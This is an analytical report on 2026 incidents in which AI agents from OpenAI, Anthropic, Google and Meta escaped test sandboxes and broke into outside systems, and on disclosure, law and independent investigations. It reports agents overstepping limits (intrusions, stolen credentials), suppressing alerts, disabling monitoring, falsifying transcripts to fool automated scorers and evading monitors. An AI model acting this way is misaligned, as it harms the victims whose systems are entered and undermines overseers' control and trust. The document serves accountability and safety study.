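During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. It used its models with the strongest hacking ability and ran them against isolated copies of its infrastructure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The agents received source code and configuration details, and had goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary.

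OpenAI says the models found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in services it ran itself. The models used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with each other across barriers meant to separate them. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses it found, reported flaws to the software's makers and improved its shutdown systems before resuming training.

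OpenAI reported no such trial before it restarted hacking tests on 7 July, so this one was an improvement in practice. It also fulfilled part of the August plan, which promised to test OpenAI's defences with its own models. But the results raise doubts about the rest of that plan, because OpenAI's agents found several further ways out a month after the company had described layered isolation as a change already made.

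The Tribune reports that OpenAI had not discovered any online escape route that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Hidden routes that took hard work to use could still exist, as could easy routes that the monitors could see. An easy but visible route is acceptable only if somebody reliably stops the run, and OpenAI's stopping procedure had failed days earlier.

The monitors have also had weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research found a way agents could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They reviewed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. In its complaint, California says OpenAI reported in early October that agents used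 inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The article does not date that behaviour, so it may have happened before the repairs.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models, and runs most of its tests, without a live internet connection. It built what it calls an offline world of stored web content, where agents can still practise searching and browsing. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, the system is not completely cut off, because staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. The agent of 20 September was also working from stored pages and got out through a supporting service, so the value of the new policy depends on how well OpenAI guards the remaining connections. Testing copies of the system may not be enough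 for this, because the September gap was a configuration error and a copy can be configured differently from the live system.

### What Anthropic had changed by 31 August

On 30 July Anthropic promised to publish a transcript, arrange an outside review, widen its monitoring and check its contractors more strictly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes its progress.

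Anthropic also revised its diagnosis in the post. In July it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in August it wrote that they reflected an operational failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing its surroundings are simulated. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The August diagnosis fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 better than the July one, and it means that closing the network could not be a complete repair.

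Anthropic made the clearest progress on monitoring. Before the incidents, it watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task before alerting someone is safer than OpenAI's procedure on 20 September, because a confused responder cannot leave the agent running. But this works only if the classifier detects the problem, and the body of the post gives no rate of missed escapes or false alarms. Unexpected connections should be fairly easy to detect, but aggressive probing will be harder because it is a normal part of hacking tests.

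Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still correcting them at the end of August.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, then restarted most of it with a modified classifier. Some environments were still awaiting human review, and others a better version of the software. In earlier reviews, staff had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty training tasks in use for longer. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

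Some of the work the post describes began before Anthropic knew of any incident. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that started in April. Anthropic concedes that this work didn't cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The reassignment suggests the company took security seriously, but it can't count as a repair.

### The new rules for contractors

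Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Hacking tests should have no internet access by default, and their only outside connection should be to the model itself. Before starting, the tester should have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should state in the prompt what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. A monitor given the scope should end any run that goes outside it.

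These rules address the failures in Irregular's tests quite directly, and an instruction cannot turn out to be false the way the statement "no internet access" did. Some tests may still use the internet, but Anthropic says that it and the evaluator will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

The rule that testers should confirm every challenge is solvable in principle may be one that is difficult to follow. Taken literally, it would exclude the many ExploitGym tasks with no known exploit, and testers have good reason to keep those tasks.

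The larger weakness is enforcement. Anthropic writes that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins" but does not say whether it will inspect the contractor's setup or accept the contractor's word. Each company could assume that the other had checked, as probably happened with Irregular. Anthropic had already resumed outside hacking tests and said the practices were in place, but an outsider can confirm only that the rules exist, not that any contractor follows them.

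Anthropic had not yet kept two of the July promises. It was only "planning to work with METR" on an independent review, and the post contained no transcript of the incidents. Anthropic promised to share more about its own analysis and METR's "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, but the disclosure alone is not evidence that the August repairs failed, because its date does not establish when the run took place. The incident would be evidence against the new controls only if the run took place under them. If it took place before August, the July search missed it. The same caution applies to Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during testing by the UK's AISI, which became public on 4 August, before Anthropic had announced its new rules.

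The table gives the state of each promise at the latest date for which there is evidence.

| Promise | Due date | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: keep high-risk runs off the internet | Described as in force on 26 August | A training run got out on 20 September; later tests found more routes | Incomplete in September; since repaired, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI: monitor reasoning in training and tests | Described as in force on 26 August | An alert within 15 minutes on 20 September | Worked in the one known case |
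| OpenAI: pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Described as in force on 26 August | The run continued for about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert | Not met if the alert was a page; otherwise the alert was probably ranked too low |
| OpenAI: stop runs automatically | None given | The automatic stop failed on 20 September | Failed once; since improved, by OpenAI's account |
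| OpenAI: attack its own defences with its own models | None given | Results published on 23 October | Kept at least once |
| OpenAI: define who may pause or restart activity | None given | Staff were confused about stopping the run on 20 September | Apparently not working by then |
| OpenAI: stay paused until it had closed the gap and done more red-teaming | When both conditions were met | Training resumed on 1 October | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
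| Anthropic: publish a transcript | None given | None in the post of 31 August | Pending on 31 August |
| Anthropic: arrange an outside review | None given; more news due "in the coming weeks" from 31 August | A METR review was planned | Pending on 31 August |
| Anthropic: widen monitoring | None given | A live classifier for tests; later checks on most other internal agent use | Largely kept, by Anthropic's account |
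| Anthropic: check contractors more strictly | None given | Written practices; outside tests resumed | Rules issued; outsiders cannot check compliance |

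## What was disclosed, to whom and how late

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion publicly on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the discovery and told the public the next day. Its disclosure came 56 days after one of its teams first saw agents on the internet, in late May. Judging how late a disclosure was requires separating the time a company took to find the incident from the time it then took to tell anyone.

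The table gives both for the tests run by four developers and, for comparison, for OpenAI's access to an Australian government health portal. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't establish the date. Anthropic's first three incidents share a row because the company found and disclosed them together.

| Incident | Began | Found by | Developer knew | Victim told | Authority told | Public told |
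|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 July; first command on Hugging Face's servers 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI in July, exact date unclear | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, test with Irregular | Unclear | Irregular, after a warning from Anthropic | 29 July | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |
| Anthropic, three incidents with Irregular | From April | Anthropic | By 24 July | Two of three by 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
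| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| Meta, test with Irregular | Unclear | Probably Irregular | Late July, by Irregular's account | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google, test with Irregular | May | Probably Irregular | Late July, by Irregular's account | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September, after a press report |
| OpenAI, Australian health portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 23 September |

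Anthropic took about three months to find its first break-in and another six days to announce it. Google apparently knew of its case for about seven weeks before confirming it, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* had published the story. Nobody outside Google can tell whether it would otherwise have disclosed it.

OpenAI quickly announced the incidents it had recognised. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the day before OpenAI made its Hugging Face announcement, it disclosed another escape, in which a pre-release model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI also disclosed the escape of 20 September within five days. But its first announcement about Hugging Face left out the agents' message board, which the public learned of in early August, and the alert that staff had let pass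 on 27 June, which became public only with the report of 26 August.

The column for authorities has the most gaps. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated about Hugging Face with unnamed law enforcement and other government bodies.

### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nothing in the public record shows that the agent was taking a hacking test, so the case is useful here only for comparing disclosure.

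Accounts differ on how serious the agent's access was. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, calls the site a health statistics portal, while California alleges that the agent accessed non-public data. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state's lawyers also refer more generally to government databases holding sensitive health information. Statistics need not identify any patient, so which account is right matters to the people whose data the portal held.

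The public heard about the Australian case roughly three months later. A week earlier, on 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Soon after the Australian case became public, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that this came out of a review of unanticipated model behaviour. If OpenAI found the Australian case in the same review, most of the delay was again in detecting it.

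### The duty to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

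Most of this definition's criteria require someone to have been hurt. A loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No known intrusion in 2026 came close to either threshold.

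The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour.

KQED reported that the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute's text is less favourable to OpenAI than that, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on a simulated target rather than deception of OpenAI. KQED also describes a test that fits the exclusion better, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

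Even so, OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Its agents defeated a control by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception. The agents did write about trying to deceive the automated graders, but a grader may not count as a control or a monitor. The state would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. If the duty did apply, the deadline would depend on the date of discovery. If that was 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. If it was 27 June, when responders understood that agents were using the package server to reach other machines, the report was due on 12 July, the day after the first command on a Hugging Face server.

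The break-ins during Irregular's tests fit the definition less well, because the network was open and the models had no barrier to subvert. The duty also falls on companies that train very large models, so it probably doesn't cover a contractor that only tests them. As described so far, the Australian case involved no injury and no deception of OpenAI. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which fits the definition more closely. If they did so by deception and outside a test, whether this met the definition would depend on how much risk it demonstrated.

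A report would have gone only to the government in any case. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and does not require companies to notify the victim. California does require companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED points out, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked. In July, Hugging Face might therefore have had to tell its users about the intrusion, while OpenAI had no clear duty to tell anybody.

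OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, head of the software firm AI Squared, told Fortune that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be needed. His objection is weaker if the new duties, like many of the existing ones, cover only developers with revenue above $500 million.

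### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Those above the revenue threshold also must not mislead people about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

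Of the statements in the earlier sections, this rule is most likely to cover OpenAI's published claim that it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic "by default". The claim concerns the management of serious risks, but it was arguably true. The false assurance of "no internet access" in Anthropic's tests was given to a model, not to the public. Google's remark that its safety checks had worked as intended concerned break-ins far below the catastrophic level.

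The exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. A company that honestly believed its test network was closed might still have been unreasonable to say so if nobody had tried to open a web page from the test machine. That would be a fair way to treat a misconfiguration, since the company did not lie but could easily have checked.

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise about test sandboxes could itself be unlawful. But this requirement covers only what a company has committed to, and OpenAI's frameworks contained few firm commitments about tests.

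### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
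- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's voluntary code of practice is more specific about timing. A company that follows it should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

The European definition is wider than California's, and the Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest candidate for meeting it. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and stole credentials, which looks like a serious breach under the code and perhaps serious harm to property under the Act. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. It is unclear whether the AI Office was among the bodies OpenAI says it contacted.

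However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before its release. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the duty did not cover it. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, because OpenAI sells a version of it. Similarly, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 but not the research model that scanned 9,000 targets. Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of production data. If these included personal data protected by EU law, Anthropic may have had to report the incident.

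Meta's and Google's cases are probably too minor to qualify on the facts those companies have given, though the unnamed source's claim that Meta's model altered its victim's systems would change that for Meta if true. The Australian case would qualify only with proof of serious harm or a breach of EU rights, and the public accounts establish neither. The Commission's power to fine these providers was not due to begin until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion.

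### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants it has yet to identify. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. No court has tested the allegations.

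California makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports that, on this claim, the state argues the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, though a state can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

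OpenAI's own chronology supports the claim of poor oversight fairly well. California alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and responders knew on 27 June that agents had left the exercise. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. California also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Because ignoring a sign is different from missing one, the state will need evidence of what particular people understood to show this.

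The claim of deception is harder to assess. California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI promised much less in its frameworks from before July, so the claim will depend largely on which other statements the state can produce.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August report, in which OpenAI wrote that a team had seen prohibited internet access in May and that its own responders found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July. The state may be referring only to the attack itself, or to something OpenAI told its investigators.

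California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into incidents and risks involving the company's models. According to the state's complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

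OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one, Myrow reports. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That complaint has some force, because other developers' models also broke into real systems, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI let a suspicious run continue.

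The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named companies would owe $400,000 together, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the order matters more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of events through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence from the public.

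### The figures of 80 and 27

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". By the date of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had told investigators about more than 50 cases it had not made public.

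The larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reporting to the state and is not a count of successful intrusions. Neither the state nor anyone else has confirmed 80 attacks. The examples in the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes them, suggest a broad definition of lost control. They include incidents at the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, but also agents that compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, reached the internet during tests or misused shared software services. An agent that left a note on OpenAI's package server might fit this definition without accessing another organisation's computer.

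Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could be misread to mean that the other 79 were similar. According to the Los Angeles Times, his office also warned that the known attacks may be the "tip of the iceberg" and said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The state therefore may not know how many of the 80 incidents affected anyone outside the company.

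It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, which appears as one incident. Anthropic treated four runs against the same company as one incident, but another company might have counted four. If OpenAI counted runs for the state and affected organisations for the public, the real gap would be smaller than it looks. The gap could also consist mostly of failed or purely internal escapes, or include break-ins that the victims still do not know about. A dated list of the outside systems each agent reached would settle this. Pusateri disputes neither number in the statements that NPR and the Associated Press quote.

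In a separate private lawsuit, four advocacy groups are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports of dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and "loss of control" events under investigation at several companies. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got round a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. All of these may be worth disclosing, but a total that combines them is a poor measure of how often models break into other people's systems.

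### The federal inquiry and other states

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has an open industry-wide investigation. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow says it followed the Hugging Face attack, whereas Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. In mid-November, Myrow had no outcome to report and noted that such investigations can take years.

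Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and a coalition of state attorneys general has asked the company for more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July. Only a few employees used the prototype, and the agents escaped from a test.

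### When delay is justified

A company that has just discovered an incident has some good reasons to wait before publishing. If OpenAI had described the flaws in its package server before the manufacturer could fix them, it would have helped attackers target other users of the same software. A small business whose website was breached with a guessed password is safer if nobody publishes its name. Early accounts also contain mistakes, and Hugging Face had to correct its description of the datasets and the length of the attack.

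Companies also have a less respectable reason to say little, which is legal exposure. According to the Associated Press, California is using OpenAI's own publications against it, including a research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers have probably noticed. Staying quiet for this reason does nothing to protect the people whose systems the model entered.

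Most of the good reasons for withholding information apply to technical details and names, so a company can usually announce that something happened while leaving both out. Anthropic did this on 30 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing whose model was responsible, and the announcement was still useful.

None of these reasons justifies keeping the news from a victim. A stolen password works until its owner changes it, and an owner who hasn't noticed the theft has no reason to change it. The operators of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package needed to know quickly, as did the three companies that Gemini entered. In May, OpenAI's agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. If the team that noticed the agents' internet access that month had traced where the agents went, OpenAI could have warned those users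 and Hugging Face about six weeks before the break-in.

Late disclosure also delays other developers. Within about two weeks of Hugging Face's first public notice, the warnings that followed had alerted four developers to break-ins their own monitoring had missed, some of them months old. If OpenAI had told its competitors in late May that agents were getting out of their sandboxes, the competitors might have started looking for break-ins two months earlier.

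## What independent investigators were allowed to see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside check on what happened inside OpenAI during the Hugging Face intrusion. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, used the agents' transcripts and messages to work out what the agents did and why. They learned a great deal about the models but much less about OpenAI's decisions, which their agreement with the company excluded.

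### How the investigation worked

On 29 July 2026 the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models, including which ones took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. After the team reported gaps in its data, OpenAI invited it back twice in August, for two days each time. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents took part or what the others were doing. For the last visit OpenAI supplied a broader set of runs that matched a simple search for use of the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens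 (word fragments) long. The team discovered only on that visit that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. Until then, they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

OpenAI also gave the researchers the contents of the message board, where they found more than 70,000 messages and files. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. This was a sensible test, though both sets of data came from OpenAI.

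The team took no fee, in line with METR's policy, but it accepted free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Nobody could have read this much material in six days without the credits, so the investigation still depended on OpenAI's generosity.

### What the investigation added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the unreleased prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the attack sped up, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined it.

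These agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents. OpenAI cannot explain their conduct by saying that a false prompt misled them, as Anthropic could for its own incidents with Claude.

The investigators disagree with Hugging Face and OpenAI about the agents' motive. Both companies thought the agents wanted solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its transcript check to reject any flag they had obtained by the wrong route. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never switched that check on. If so, the agents broke into a real company partly to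 get around a check that was not running, and OpenAI's scoring could have counted a flag obtained by cheating as a success.

That missing check may also explain why two figures differ. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved using the intended flaw, whereas OpenAI found 22% that no model had solved. Both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes capture the flag through a different flaw.

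The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, and the team found clear evidence of this in at least 96. These cases were all small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out. This complicates any investigation that relies on transcripts, including Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs.

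### What it cannot confirm about OpenAI's report

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security breach and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It also left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm the claims in it.

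The two reports appeared on the same day, but they only partly support each other. The investigators had independent grounds for saying that agents in separate runs worked together, that the prototype was mainly responsible, and that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July. They also read a transcript from the first agent believed to have taken administrator control of the package server on 26 June.

The investigators cannot confirm when OpenAI's staff first learned that agents were reaching the internet, why responders let the 27 June run continue, or what the company's leaders knew when tests resumed on 7 July. The public has only OpenAI's chronology for these points, which matter most in judging its conduct. The investigators also did not test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including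 the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but advisers working on a company's own response are a weaker check than investigators who publish under their own names.

Even within the agreed dates, some findings are less certain than others because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may be too charitable. The team did not notice them lying but was not confident that it would have. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent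 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The message count is probably reliable, since ordinary software can produce it. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on interpretation, so the disagreement with OpenAI over the motive should carry less weight.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report, and removed some details of how it had trained the prototype. The investigators state at the top of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. This assurance is useful because readers can learn whether a redaction matters without seeing what was redacted, but it covers only conclusions about the seven agreed questions.

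METR had set out in July what a full inquiry would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those requirements with what the team had at OpenAI.

| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the prototype; OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
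| Complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| For a still deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
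| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR also wanted independent researchers to judge whether a company's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Without access to the training data, the team could describe what the agents did in July but could not establish how OpenAI came to train a model that behaved this way.

### The dispute over independence

On 9 September two senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the terms of the investigation. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, complained of the "limited information" that OpenAI had let its "partner auditors" investigate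 (quoted in Common Dreams, *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*). He also wrote that OpenAI had redacted many important details about the incident (reported in CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*).

The senators were right that the investigation's scope was narrow. It covered the events of one week, so it could not answer a question about May, however much OpenAI cooperated. There is less support for the suspicion that OpenAI obstructed the team within that scope. Wijk and colleagues describe staff as forthcoming and say that OpenAI supplied broader data when they asked, although they could not search the company's systems themselves.

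Researchers with no access to OpenAI found part of the wider activity that the invited investigators had agreed not to pursue. According to Blumenthal's letter, they found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. CNA, citing Reuters, adds that the agents had also used more than ten other websites. Wijk and colleagues had noticed some communication outside the package server and judged it a small minority of the relevant traffic. They may well be right about the week they studied, but the wider pattern was out of scope.

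Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, make the more basic objection that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". On this view, better terms would not be enough, because a company could still refuse access. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and can call on groups such as METR for expertise.

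The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had been explicit that its review would be brief and would not look for root causes. The paper defends the arrangement, arguing that OpenAI set "an excellent precedent" by letting outsiders into a live investigation and giving them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also argues that if the first company to do this suffered for it, others would have a reason to keep investigators out.

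The investigators acknowledge that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are so candid, though the admission also supports the critics. Investigators who refuse a fee remove one source of pressure, but they still need to be invited back. The argument from precedent is still reasonable while no law requires access, provided that later reviews get better terms.

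METR's president, Chris Painter, argued for wider disclosure before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter urged companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards and incidents of unwanted behaviour. Painter also warned that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. His colleagues had faced the same problem when they tried to read the transcripts.

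Altman was absent from the hearing, and Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore heard about the intrusion from the head of an organisation that had studied one week of it, while Altman's company held the rest of the evidence.

### METR's other reviews

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and gave it extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by breaking out of sandboxes or hiding what they had done. METR (2026) graded the incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had tried to hide.

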